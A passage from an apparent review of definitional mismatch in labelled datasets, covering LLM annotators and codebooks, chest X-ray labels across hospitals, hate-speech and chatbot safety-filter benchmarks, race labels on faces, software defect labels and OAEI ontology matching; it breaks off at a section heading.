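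Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, came closer to testing a change in a category's boundary. They took five datasets of toxic or hateful comments, each with its own definition, and had nine models judge the comments using the definition from a different dataset. The models evidently responded to the change. Narrow definitions, which require an attack on people for traits such as race or religion, made them flag too few comments, by 7 to 12 percentage points. Broad definitions, such as one from online gaming that covers any disruptive behaviour, made them flag too many, by 9 to 13 points. Psychologists found similar sensitivity to wording in *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (Anglin, Milan and colleagues, 2026). For a difficult concept, the best prompt improved agreement with human coders by up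 to 65% over a poor one.

But a change in the total does not show that the right labels changed. Given a narrow definition, a model could apply the hate speech label more strictly to all comments, and drop some clear cases along with the contested ones. Checking this would require comments that people have labeled under both definitions.

Halterman and Keith's elephant test checks individual items. They added a note to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and a sentence in support of elephants to the document. The answer should change only when both additions are present, so they tried all four combinations and required a correct answer to each. Mistral and Llama-3.1-8B did poorly. The exclusion is as artificial as a swapped name, but it changes which documents the category covers, and the instruction is very simple. The test is also strict, since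 a model that mislabels the unaltered document fails however it handles the exclusion.

Casanova and colleagues measured how often a better prompt corrects a model's mistakes. Their models were first given only the category's name and asked to label comments. Definitions, examples and automatic prompt improvement then corrected 34.8% of the errors on average, but only 20.8% of those made with more than 90% stated confidence. These figures count every disagreement with a dataset's labels as an error, although the labels may not follow the dataset's own definition. One borrowed definition of hate speech produced slightly higher accuracy than the datasets' own definitions (82.6% against 82.0%), which is some sign of such a mismatch. Some of the remaining "errors" may therefore be correct applications of the written definition.

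The models' stated confidence averaged between 85% and 91% whichever definition they received, so it did not indicate when a definition came from the wrong dataset. Casanova and colleagues interpret it as confidence that the answer fits the instructions, which can be high even when the instructions are wrong for the purpose.

### Larger and newer models

The models in the two swap tests and in Halterman and Keith's experiments have 7 to 70 billion parameters and came out in 2024 or earlier. Much stronger models were available by 2026 and may follow unusual definitions better, but size alone doesn't guarantee this. In Casanova and colleagues' experiments, better prompts corrected 44% of errors for a model with 24 billion parameters, 31% for a Llama model with 70 billion, and 38% for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion.

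In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested newer models in a different way. They took one yes-or-no category from each of 14 political science studies and gave the same codebook to 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The three researchers also labelled the same texts independently. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect.

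| Studies | Agreement among the three people | Agreement of models with people, leaving out Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Disagreement among the models was also about three times as high on texts the people had disagreed on. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that many disagreements come from ambiguous texts and codebooks, and that recent models label about as reliably as attentive people.

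This is good evidence that the models produce human-like labels, but weaker evidence that they apply the supplied definition. People and models would agree just as well if both used the everyday meaning of "moral rhetoric" or "gun control". Testing whether the models follow the definition requires a codebook that departs from everyday meaning.

One part of the study does bear on adherence. When the researchers rewrote an unclear codebook, most of the recent models agreed more with the people using the new version, so the wording did influence them. Mistral-7B, the main model in Mishra and colleagues' experiments, agreed with them less. The swap tests therefore probably exaggerate the problem for the best current models, though these results can't establish by how much. But the problem hasn't disappeared, since even with the human raters' definitions, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged far too many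 comments that repeated the word "you".

### Consistent answers to the wrong question

A model could apply a definition faithfully and still miss the intended concept. Researchers who use language models often check that repeated runs give the same labels, which measures reliability, not validity. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) show how much the two can differ in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*. They used a European Commission consultation on regulating AI, in which 348 companies, public bodies, citizens and others had both submitted a text and answered survey questions about their concerns. A large model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, scored each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and support for explainable AI.

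The model's scores were almost identical across five runs, with agreement of at least 0.994 out of 1. The correlation between these scores and the same participants' survey answers was 0.029 for safety, 0.097 for explainability and 0.176 for rights. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, so the safety scores had almost no linear relationship with the survey answers.

The researchers asked the model whether a text talks about safety risks, while the survey asked people how concerned they were about them. A company may be only mildly worried about safety but discuss it at length because regulators expect it to. Business associations sounded more concerned in their texts than in their survey answers, by about one point on a standardised scale, while public authorities sounded less concerned.

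Batzdorfer and Santagiustina then rewrote the prompt so that the model had to predict the survey answers, and added a detailed scale and examples. The correlations still ranged only from 0.046 to 0.163. The texts may not contain the information, in which case no definition would help. Human coders reading the same texts could have tested that explanation, but the study had none. The study also doesn't show that the survey answers are the better measure, since people can slant those too. The model's scores might be more suitable for a study of how organisations talk about AI in public.

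*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) separates errors that come from an incomplete definition from errors in applying it. A more accurate model reduces only the errors in applying the definition. If a researcher wants to count expressions of opposition but forgets to say in the codebook that supportive rallies don't count, a model that applies the codebook perfectly will count every one of those rallies. Expert coders using the same codebook will count them too, so comparing the model's labels with theirs will not reveal the mistake.

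## Comparisons of datasets that use the same category names

Researchers who compare published datasets can study the category boundaries that hospitals, companies and research groups have drawn, although they can't control the items as they could in an experiment. They usually train a model on each dataset and test it on the others. If the model does worse on the other datasets, the datasets may define the category differently or contain different kinds of items.

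### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

*On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to more than 200,000 chest X-rays. Most came from four large collections: ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), PadChest from a hospital in Alicante, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital. The researchers used the published descriptions to match 18 findings across collections, though no single collection labels all 18.

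They trained three networks on each collection, averaged the outputs, and measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random image with the finding above a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models transferred best between collections for cardiomegaly, edema and effusion (fluid around the lungs). For some of the findings, the table gives the share of images with a definite label that were marked positive.

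| Finding | NIH | PadChest | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 2.5% | 8.7% | 10.4% | 33.9% | Among the best |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.3% | 0.2% | 3.3% | 42.0% | Among the best |
| Pneumonia | 0.5% | 3.3% | 6.1% | 16.0% | Poor to and from NIH |
| Infiltration | 11.7% | 7.1% | – | – | Worst |

The model trained on NIH data did poorly on pneumonia. Models trained on other datasets did poorly on NIH's pneumonia labels but well on each other's. The rarity of pneumonia at NIH can't alone explain this, because edema was even rarer there and transferred well. For infiltration, a loose term for something abnormal in the lung, Cohen and colleagues describe the results as inverted between NIH and PadChest. They also show images labelled as infiltration for which the model trained on one of these datasets predicts a high probability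 and the model trained on the other predicts a low one.

However, good transfer doesn't prove that two hospitals share a definition. Suppose one hospital calls a heart enlarged when it takes up more than 50% of the chest's width, and another when it takes up more than 55% (invented figures). A model that measured this ratio perfectly would have an AUC of 1 at both hospitals, because it would rank every enlarged heart above every normal one under either rule. The hospitals would still label hearts between 50% and 55% differently.

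Something like this may have happened with cardiomegaly. The NIH model performed well on most collections, but its predictions about which hearts were enlarged generally differed from those of the other models. A badly placed cut-off is unlikely to be the cause, because Cohen and colleagues reset each model's cut-off for every test set. They also found models that performed poorly even though their predictions matched closely.

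### Relabelled images and separate outputs

A more direct test is to compare two sets of labels for the same images. Other teams had relabelled some of NIH's images, and for pneumonia, the F1 between NIH's labels and the new ones was only 10%. But the new labels came from a Kaggle competition in which a radiologist marked each image for lung opacity, and Cohen and colleagues counted every opacity as pneumonia, although pneumonia is only one cause of opacity. If 30 of 100 images show an opacity and 2 of those 30 show pneumonia, the F1 between the two sets of labels is 4/32, or 12.5%, even if nobody has made a mistake.

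The 10% is therefore weak evidence of whether radiologists disagree over pneumonia, though it illustrates how easily a mismatch arises when two categories are given the same name. Comparing the Kaggle labels with a relabelling by Google is fairer because both covered opacity, and that comparison gave an F1 of 73%. Google's three raters disagreed about opacity on 10% of images, so ordinary disagreement between readers probably explains some of the remaining gap.

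Cohen and colleagues also trained one network with 90 outputs, one for each of the 18 findings in each of five sets of labels. The network turned every image into a list of 1,024 numbers, and each output applied its own weights to that list. If "NIH nodule" and "PadChest nodule" had the same weights, they would give the same answer for every image. They then added a penalty that pulled the weights for findings with the same name toward each other, but the weights for mass, nodule, fibrosis, lung lesion and pleural thickening still did not merge.

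This suggests the network needed different rules to fit the different labels. But each of those five findings was labelled in only two of the four main collections, so the result is based on few comparisons. The network might also have needed different weights because different hospitals' equipment records the same nodule as different numbers.

### Patients, scanners and report-reading software

Cohen and colleagues conclude that researchers should worry more about concept shift than covariate shift. They argue that if only the images differed, it would be surprising for more than half of the findings to transfer well while the rest varied so much. However, different scanners could affect some findings more than others. Cohen's team had shrunk every image to 224 by 224 pixels, and a nodule may be lost in a small, blurry picture that still shows an enlarged heart.

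The labels could also differ because of how hospitals produced them. In most of these collections, software extracted the findings from radiologists' written reports. Cohen and colleagues doubt that the software is the main problem, since two such programs disagreed on at most 0.6% of MIMIC-CXR's definite labels for any finding. But when a finding is rare, a low disagreement rate can still affect a large share of the positive labels. One program marked 972 images in their data as showing a fracture, while the other marked 696, or 28% fewer. The two programs could also make the same mistakes.

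A later study looked at both explanations. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of network on each of the same four collections. They used only X-rays taken from one direction and only six labels, leaving out infiltration because it was too broad. These are the average AUCs for DenseNet161, which had the highest AUC at home in three of the four collections:

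| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| NIH | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

Many of the models' scores on datasets they weren't trained on are close to chance. The most informative pair is CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, because the same program extracted the labels for both, using the same list of findings. Models trained on either one did very badly on the other, which suggests that differences between label lists or programs aren't the main problem. The hospitals' radiologists may write reports differently, but that seems unlikely to reduce an average over six labels to chance.

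The type of network also affected the scores more than differences in label definitions alone can explain. Among networks trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest, ResNet101 scored 0.880 and ResNeXt101 scored 0.543. Both had the same training and test labels, so the difference must come from what each network had learned to rely on in the images.

Rafferty and Rajan trained a classifier to identify which collection an X-ray came from. Its average sensitivity was 98.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Hospitals leave traces in X-rays, such as text markers and differences in contrast. A model can wrongly rely on these traces to fit each collection's labeling habits, as in the earlier theoretical example where the input shows its source.

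They also had two radiologists review 120 images from each of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, 20 for each of the six labels. The radiologists agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels overall, and 15% to 45% of the pneumonia labels. For about 20% of the images, the radiologists disagreed with each other about whether the label was right.

Most of the rejected labels seem to be mistakes by the software. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist rejected the label for 70 images. The original report supported the radiologist in 64 of these cases, the label in 5 and neither in 1. In one MIMIC-CXR report, the doctor found nothing "to suggest pneumonia", but the software recorded pneumonia. The label differs from the doctor's finding here because the software misread a sentence, not because pneumonia was defined differently. This evidence weakens Cohen and colleagues' suggestion that better automatic labelling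 may not be the solution.

The radiologists accepted the label "lung cancer" for only 15% to 40% of the images, but neither collection uses that name. On a radiologist's advice, Rafferty and Rajan had applied it to images labeled "lung lesion" in the collections. Not every lung lesion is cancer, so some of the disagreement probably comes from renaming the category.

Cohen and colleagues recommend treating each prediction as defined by its training data, for example as "NIH pneumonia". They advise against retraining a model on data from the hospital that will use it. Such retraining could teach the model the hospital's mistakes. But if the hospital has its own deliberate and sensible definition, retraining on its labels is the natural way to teach the model that definition.

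### Why separate collections leave the cause open

If hospital A's images never look like hospital B's, there are two ways to explain their labels. The hospitals may use different definitions, or they may share a single rule that treats A-like images one way and B-like images another. Both explanations fit every label in both collections, so no analysis of those labels could distinguish between them. Chest X-rays come close to this situation because a classifier can easily recognise where an image came from.

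If some images do look alike, the researcher can check whether A and B label them differently. A difference would establish concept shift, but not its cause. A and B may define the category differently, one hospital's doctors may have seen the patient's earlier scans, or one program may have systematically misread more reports.

Having both sources label the same images removes differences between patients and scanners, but the labellers still differ in training, in what they can see and in how carefully they work. Isolating the effect of the definitions would require an experiment that randomly assigned the two definitions to similar labellers working on the same images. If both sources have written down their definitions, a researcher can still read them without running an experiment and find items on which they conflict.

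### Definitions of hateful and toxic speech

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared six English-language datasets, whose definitions range from a sentence or two to long lists of criteria. In the dataset they call Waseem, hate speech includes supporting certain hashtags and, in some circumstances, having an offensive screen name. In the one they call Davidson, a tweet counts as hate speech if it expresses hatred toward a group or is meant to insult or humiliate its members. HatEval, a dataset about women and immigrants, lists many specific claims and attitudes in its definition.

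An invented comment shows where they come apart: "Refugees get a free flat while our pensioners wait years for one."

| Dataset and category | Relevant part of the definition | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| HatEval, hate speech | Presenting a group as "competitors in the distribution of government resources" | Yes |
| Waseem, hate speech | Criticising a minority "without a well founded argument" | Depends on the facts about housing |
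| Davidson, hate speech | Expressing hatred, or intending to insult or humiliate | Probably no |
| TRAC, covert aggression | An indirect attack, often in insincerely polite language | Possibly |
| Wikipedia comments, toxicity | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave | Probably no |

The first three rows have the same category name but three different answers, and the answers could differ this way without any rater making a mistake. The Wikipedia comments came without a definition, so the last row uses Perspective API's definition, which Fortuna and colleagues assumed applies. Their sixth dataset covers only misogyny and has no category for this comment.

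In the Davidson dataset, "hateful" and "offensive" are mutually exclusive, while a comment in the Wikipedia data can have several labels. Categories can also conflict within one dataset. "Obscene" is supposed to be a kind of toxicity in the Wikipedia data, but 317 comments are labelled obscene and not toxic.

Fortuna and colleagues then compared the messages themselves. They turned each message into a list of numbers that reflects its vocabulary, averaged the lists for each category, and measured the distances between the averages. Some categories that should have been close were not. For example, Waseem's "sexism" was nearer to the Wikipedia data's "toxic" than to the other dataset's "misogynous". But these distances also reflect subject matter. If one team collected tweets about a television programme and another collected tweets about politicians, the averages would differ even if both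 teams used the same definition.

Finally, Fortuna and colleagues ran Perspective API's toxicity classifier on all six datasets. For hate speech, its F1 was highest on Davidson, lower on HatEval and lowest on the Wikipedia comments. It did badly on the TRAC dataset's "aggression", especially covert aggression. They conclude that TRAC's "aggression" cannot be merged with "toxicity", and that differing definitions make most of the datasets incompatible.

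The classifier results are weaker evidence for this than the definitions, because F1 also depends on how common the category is. About 83% of Davidson's tweets are hateful or offensive, while about 10% of the Wikipedia comments have any of the negative labels. A classifier that found 80% of toxic messages and wrongly flagged 10% of the others in both datasets would have an F1 of about 0.88 on the first and 0.6 on the second. Davidson and colleagues also started their search from a list of hateful terms, so many of their messages are probably easy to recognise.

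### "Harmful" in the datasets behind chatbot filters

Developers of chatbots face a similar problem when they choose data for a moderation filter, a model that checks requests and answers for harmful content. Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2026), in *PAM*, tested 12 filters on seven public safety benchmarks, including BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0. These are the F1 scores for five of the filters:

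| Filter | BeaverTails | WildGuardMix | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9b | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| GPT-OSS-safeguard | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Expguard-7b | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| PAM's own filter | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

GPT-OSS-safeguard scores higher than ShieldGemma on WildGuardMix but lower on Aegis 2.0. The benchmarks may define "harmful" differently, with each filter better suited to one of the definitions. But the ranking could also reverse under the same definition if harmful items are more common in one benchmark, because this raises the F1 of a filter that flags content readily.

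PAM's filter scored highest of the 12 filters on BeaverTails but didn't lead on the other two benchmarks in the table. Its extra training data included 44,000 examples from BeaverTails and 6,000 from WildGuardMix. This fits the prediction that a model learns the definition used by whichever source supplies most of its labels, though the filter may also have benefited from training on BeaverTails' topics and style.

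Safety datasets also differ in what they are judging. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, compare datasets for chatbots that accept pictures. Suppose a user uploads an ordinary photograph of a house and asks how to break in without being noticed, and the chatbot refuses. This exchange is unsafe if the label describes the request and safe if it describes the picture or the answer:

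- LLaVAGuard labels only pictures, so the exchange would enter that dataset as safe.
- VLGuard labels pictures and requests, so it would record a safe picture and an unsafe request.
- MMDS labels requests and answers, so it would record an unsafe request and a safe answer.
- BeaverTails-V collects only unsafe requests and labels the pictures and answers, so it would record a safe picture and a safe answer.

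Merging the four datasets under the heading "safe or unsafe" would create a mismatch even if all the annotators agreed about burglary. The datasets also use different scales. VLGuard and MMDS have two levels of safety, BeaverTails-V has three, and LLaVAGuard has four. A middle level on one scale has no obvious place on another.

Wang and colleagues ran three existing filters on the same requests and answers to label their own data, and found that the filters often disagreed. Differences between collections can't explain this, because the items were identical. One filter processes only text, so the disagreement could come from its labeling the items without the pictures. That filter also has three possible verdicts, while the other two have only "safe" and "unsafe".

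Wang and colleagues sorted the 12 possible combinations of verdicts into five levels instead of taking a majority vote, with disputed items in the middle three. When human annotators compared pairs of items, they judged the higher-level item riskier 80.2% of the time if the items were two or more levels apart, and 61.8% of the time if the levels were adjacent. The levels are therefore informative about risk, and a developer can use them to find likely contested cases.

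### Three groups of labellers and the same videos

*MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025) had three kinds of labeller judge the same 19,422 YouTube videos using the same six categories of harm: misinformation, hate and harassment, addictive content, clickbait, sexual content and physical harm. The labellers were "experts" (ten trained communication students), crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the language model GPT-4-Turbo.

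| Labellers | Harmful | Harmless | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained students | 77.8% | 17.0% | 5.2% |
| Crowdworkers, majority of three | 65.2% | 22.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, majority of three runs | 54.0% | 40.3% | 5.7% |

These totals alone imply that the students labelled at least 18% of the videos harmful when the model labelled them harmless. The students most often chose clickbait as the type of harm, while the other two labellers most often chose misinformation.

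The students, the model and the crowdworkers all gave the same verdict on 29.3% of the videos, calling 26.3% harmful and 3.0% harmless. If each had assigned verdicts at random in the proportions shown in the table, they would have agreed almost as often, calling about 27% harmful and 1.5% harmless. When Jo and Wojcieszak treated the students' verdicts as correct, the AUC was 0.70 for the model and 0.52 for the crowdworkers, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

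Careless work explains some of this. Agreement among the crowdworkers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.21. The three runs of GPT-4-Turbo reached 0.78, and the students agreed on 88% of the harmful-or-harmless verdicts that the researchers checked, so carelessness is a less likely explanation for the gap between the model and the students. However, the students watched or skimmed the video, while the model received 14 still frames, a thumbnail, the title, the description and up to 3,000 words of transcript.

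The list of harms could also have led them to disagree. It includes online gameplay as addictive content, so an ordinary recording of someone playing a video game is "harmful" by the written rule but not in the everyday sense. Training probably made the students more willing to apply the rule. If so, the disagreement would resemble the results of the swap tests, where language models tended to keep the familiar meaning of a word. Jo and Wojcieszak's data could help test this explanation, which predicts an especially large gap on gaming videos.

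The researchers had searched for videos likely to be harmful, so the 78% doesn't estimate how much of YouTube is harmful. But a filter trained on the students' labels would be much stricter than one trained on the model's. A company could also use the videos that at least two of the three groups called harmful, which Jo and Wojcieszak offer as "ground truth". This would favour whatever boundary two of the groups happened to share.

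### Race labels in collections of faces

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, studied four collections of face photographs that label people as Black, White, East Asian or South Asian. These labels usually come without definitions. Developers use them to check whether a system works equally well for each group, so a fairness result from one collection may not hold under another's categories.

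Khan and Fu trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on all four. The classifiers matched 81% to 93% of the labels in their own collection and, on average, 72% to 81% in the others. They agreed with one another most on which faces were Black (a kappa of 0.78) and least on which were White (0.62).

The researchers then tried to find out whether the collections had conflicting rules or just contained different faces. They split each collection into three parts with no person in more than one part, trained a classifier on each part, and compared the three classifiers' verdicts on faces from the other collections. On average, classifiers trained on parts of one collection agreed with each other more than classifiers trained on the four whole collections did, although they had only a third of the training data:

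| Faces from | Agreement across collections | Agreement within a collection |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 0.673 | 0.716 |
| FairFace | 0.549 | 0.596 |
| LAOFIW | 0.709 | 0.776 |
| RFW | 0.727 | 0.746 |

Khan and Fu interpret this as evidence of conflicting rules. It does show that small training sets are not the main cause of the disagreement. But the three parts of a collection share the same photograph sources, mix of people and labelling habits, any of which could make the classifiers agree. The differences are also modest, and one of the four collections, LAOFIW, did not fit the pattern.

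Two further tests show which people the classifiers disagree about more clearly than they show why. In two of the collections, which have many photographs of each person, the classifiers repeatedly disagreed about certain people, which random mistakes would not produce. Khan and Fu also gathered 27 to 49 photographs from each of eight ethnic groups. Agreement was almost perfect for Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94) but low for Filipinos (0.47) and Balochi people (0.35). The classifiers seem to disagree about people who don't look like a common stereotype of any category.

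These classifiers saw only cropped faces, while clothing or background may have influenced the original labellers. A category like race may also have no intended concept to recover until the developer says whether it means ancestry, how people describe themselves or how strangers see them.

### Software defects under two labelling rules

Software engineers train models to predict which parts of a program contain defects. They extract the labels from the project's history, using rules explicit enough to compare. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *An extensive empirical study of inconsistent labels in multi-version-project defect data sets*, looked for modules whose label changed between versions of a program even though their code did not. In five datasets, more than 90% of the versions contained such modules.

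One file in the Apache project Tika had identical code in 18 versions, but the dataset marks it as defective in the first ten and clean in the last eight. Inconsistent labels like these affect less than 3% of modules in every version of Eclipse, a programming tool, and more than a third in every version of Xalan, a program for processing documents.

Two of the datasets cover the same versions of the same nine projects but label defects by different rules. One marks a module as defective if developers changed it while fixing a bug within six months of the version's release. The other marks a module as defective if developers changed it to fix a bug whose report lists that version as the first affected, however long the fix took. Only the second rule counts a bug that first appeared in a version and took nine months to fix, while only the first counts a bug from an earlier version that developers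 fixed within the six months.

| Project | Defective modules, six-month rule | Defective modules, bug-report rule |
|---|---|---|
| HBase | 6–7% | 21–27% |
| Derby | 7–9% | 14–34% |
| Hive | 2–4% | 8–19% |
| Groovy | 11–14% | 3–9% |

The code is identical in the two datasets, so covariate shift can't explain these differences. In HBase, at least 14% of the modules in every version must be contested cases. By the earlier error bound, the two error rates of any single set of predictions must therefore add up to at least 14%. Some of the disagreement is due to faulty records, because developers forget to mention bugs or enter the wrong version. But given how different the rules are, faulty records alone are unlikely to have tripled HBase's rate.

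Identical code can also need different labels. If a library that the program depends on changes, a module that used to work may fail although nobody has edited it. Both labels are then correct, but a model that receives only measurements of the code cannot tell the two situations apart, because the state of the library is hidden context.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect on predictions by training pairs of models, one on all the data and one without the inconsistently labelled modules, and testing both on modules with consistent labels. Including the inconsistent modules could considerably change a model's performance, and could also change which real defects it found and which features of the code seemed most important. Programmers using two models with the same score might therefore inspect different files.

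Liu and colleagues recommend removing the inconsistent modules before training. This is sensible when nobody knows which labels are wrong, but it also removes many of the cases that would teach a model where the boundary lies. A team that has decided which labeling rule it wants could relabel those modules instead. The test set also left out the inconsistent modules, so the experiment measures how training on them affects predictions for other code. It doesn't show how well either model would handle the inconsistent modules.

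## Tests of matching one category system to another

Anyone who merges two labelled datasets has to decide which of their categories correspond. Cohen and colleagues did this for 18 X-ray findings by reading the published descriptions, but some category systems have tens of thousands of entries, too many to compare by hand. Computer scientists have spent more than two decades building programs, called matchers, that compare ontologies automatically. A matcher produces an ontology alignment, a set of statements about how the categories of one ontology correspond to those of another.

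### Relations between categories

Each statement in an alignment, called a correspondence, gives one category from each ontology, the relation between them and usually a confidence between 0 and 1. If P and Q are the sets of items that the two categories cover, there are five possible relations:

| Relation of P to Q | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | P and Q cover the same items | "Surname" and "last name" |
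| Narrower | Q covers everything in P and more | "Poster session" and "session" |
| Broader | P covers everything in Q and more | "Session" and "poster session" |
| Partial overlap | They share some items, and each has others | "Speaker" and "author" |
| Disjoint | They share no items | "Paper" and "person" |

If P and Q have the same name, every relation except equivalence is a definitional mismatch.

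The relation between two categories also determines which labels a developer can reuse. A developer who needs pictures of sessions can use pictures labelled "poster session", but one who needs poster sessions can't use everything labelled "session". If the categories only partly overlap, a developer can't safely convert either label to the other.

### How a matcher works

Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, give an example from anatomy. An ontology of the mouse contains "alveolus epithelium", the lining of the lung's air sacs, and an ontology of the human body contains "Alveolar_Epithelium". A matcher would typically handle the pair like this:

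1. It looks for candidates with similar names or synonyms. The human entry lists "Epithelia of lung alveoli" as a synonym, for example. Some matchers also use a language model to turn each entry into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and look for entries with similar numbers.
2. It compares the neighbours in each hierarchy. The parent category is "lung epithelium" in one ontology and "Epithelium" in the other, which supports the match.
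3. It checks whether the match contradicts anything that the two ontologies state.
4. It outputs the correspondence if the confidence is high enough.

Many matchers skip some of these steps, especially the logical check. OAEI (2025), the results page for a yearly contest between matchers, describes two principles for this check. One of them, the consistency principle, forbids matches that make it impossible for a category to have members. Suppose one ontology describes a "review" as a document, another describes it as an event, and one of them states that nothing can be both. If a matcher declares the two categories equivalent, nothing can be a review in the merged ontology.

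The conservativity principle forbids matches that create a new relation between two categories of the same ontology. Suppose ontology A lists presenters and authors separately, while ontology B treats presenters as a kind of author. Matching presenters to presenters and authors to authors would imply that every presenter in A is an author, a relation that A does not contain. A similar violation, which makes every invited speaker the author of a paper, was among the ten most common in 2025.

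A violation of conservativity is only a warning, because the new relation may be true. For example, another of the ten makes every PowerPoint presentation a document, which seems reasonable. Passing both checks doesn't show that a match is right, because two categories can overlap by half without contradicting anything the ontologies state.

### The 2025 evaluation

The contest is the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI). Its organisers compare each matcher's output with a reference alignment, a list of correspondences that they treat as correct. If M is the matcher's output and R is the reference, then

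precision = |M ∩ R| / |M|

recall = |M ∩ R| / |R|

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A matcher that outputs 8 correspondences, 6 of which are among the 10 in the reference, has a precision of 75%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of about 67%.

*Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports on 20 systems in 12 tracks. The tracks cover subjects including anatomy, conference organisation, biomedicine, archaeology, recycling and product catalogues. Some also test a particular skill, such as matching across languages or using answers from a simulated expert.

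The highest F1 in the anatomy track was 0.941, from a system called Matcha. Matching only identical names would score 0.766. The conference track was harder:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Consistency violations | Conservativity violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 107 | 111 |
| LogMap | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0 | 21 |
| Matcha | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 115 | 90 |
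| Agent-OM | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 136 | 101 |
| LSMatch | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0 | 2 |
| Identical names only | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.53 | – | – |

ALIN and LogMap have almost the same F1, but ALIN's matches leave a total of 107 categories across all pairs of ontologies unable to have members, while LogMap's leave none. Someone choosing a matcher by F1 alone would miss this difference. LSMatch also has few violations, but it found no more of the reference matches than comparing identical names does.

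Matchers seem to rely heavily on names. One track uses entries that each link drugs, genes and symptoms but have no name. LogMap found no matches between these entries until the organisers added names, and changing the linked drugs, genes or symptoms then made no difference to the matches. In the recycling track, all of Matcha's highest-confidence matches were wrong. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues conclude from the errors in that track that comparing names can mislead, and that matchers should take more account of meaning. A matcher that relies on names is least useful for finding definitional mismatches, because the names in those cases are the same.

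### Language models and older matchers

Language models have improved some matchers, but they haven't replaced the older methods. Agent-OM, which Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2025) describe in *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*, uses language models throughout. LogMapLLM is the older LogMap with a language model added to judge doubtful matches. These are the F1 scores on the five biomedical tasks for systems that received no reference matches as training data:

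| Subject | LogMap | LogMapLLM | Agent-OM | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 0.867 | 0.907 | 0.753 | 0.908 (LogMap-Bio) |
| Genetic and rare diseases | 0.589 | 0.626 | 0.375 | 0.715 (LogMap-Bio) |
| Body parts | 0.651 | 0.682 | – | 0.790 (BERTMap) |
| Drugs | 0.745 | 0.760 | 0.446 | 0.760 (LogMapLLM) |
| Tumours | 0.736 | 0.782 | 0.211 | 0.782 (LogMapLLM) |

Adding a language model to LogMap helped in every task, but LogMap-Bio, which instead looks up further biomedical ontologies, did better than this combination in two of them. Agent-OM did poorly here but came second in anatomy, with an F1 of 0.920. It also had the highest average in a multilingual archaeology track, though at only 0.33. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues see little progress by the best systems in the older tracks overall.

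These scores may underrate language models. *Crowd-OM* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2026) points out that these models find plausible matches missing from the reference lists, and that the scoring counts each one as an error. Nobody has checked enough of these matches to say how much the scores would change.

Many ontology entries have little besides a name to convey their meaning, so *GenOM* (Song, Chen and Schmidt, 2026) uses a language model to write a definition of each category from its name, synonyms and parent categories. It uses these definitions to find the ten most similar categories in the other ontology for each category. A second model then answers YES or NO to whether each pair matches. GenOM keeps pairs that have both high similarity and high confidence, measured by the probability the model gives to YES, and adds the matches found by two programs that compare names.

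On the 2024 versions of the five biomedical tasks, GenOM had the highest F1 in three. It beat the runner-up by 0.002 to 0.011, and none of the runners-up used a large language model. Its advantage over earlier systems built on language models was clearest on body parts, where it scored 0.771 and two of those systems scored about 0.25.

A generated definition could also hide a mismatch. If an ontology uses "protest" in an unusual sense but doesn't explain it, the language model will probably give the usual meaning. It would do the same for the other ontology, so the two definitions would agree even though the categories differ. Mishra and colleagues found a similar tendency toward familiar meanings in their swap tests. Song and colleagues did not test for this problem, and the reference lists may contain few such cases.

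### Matches other than equivalence

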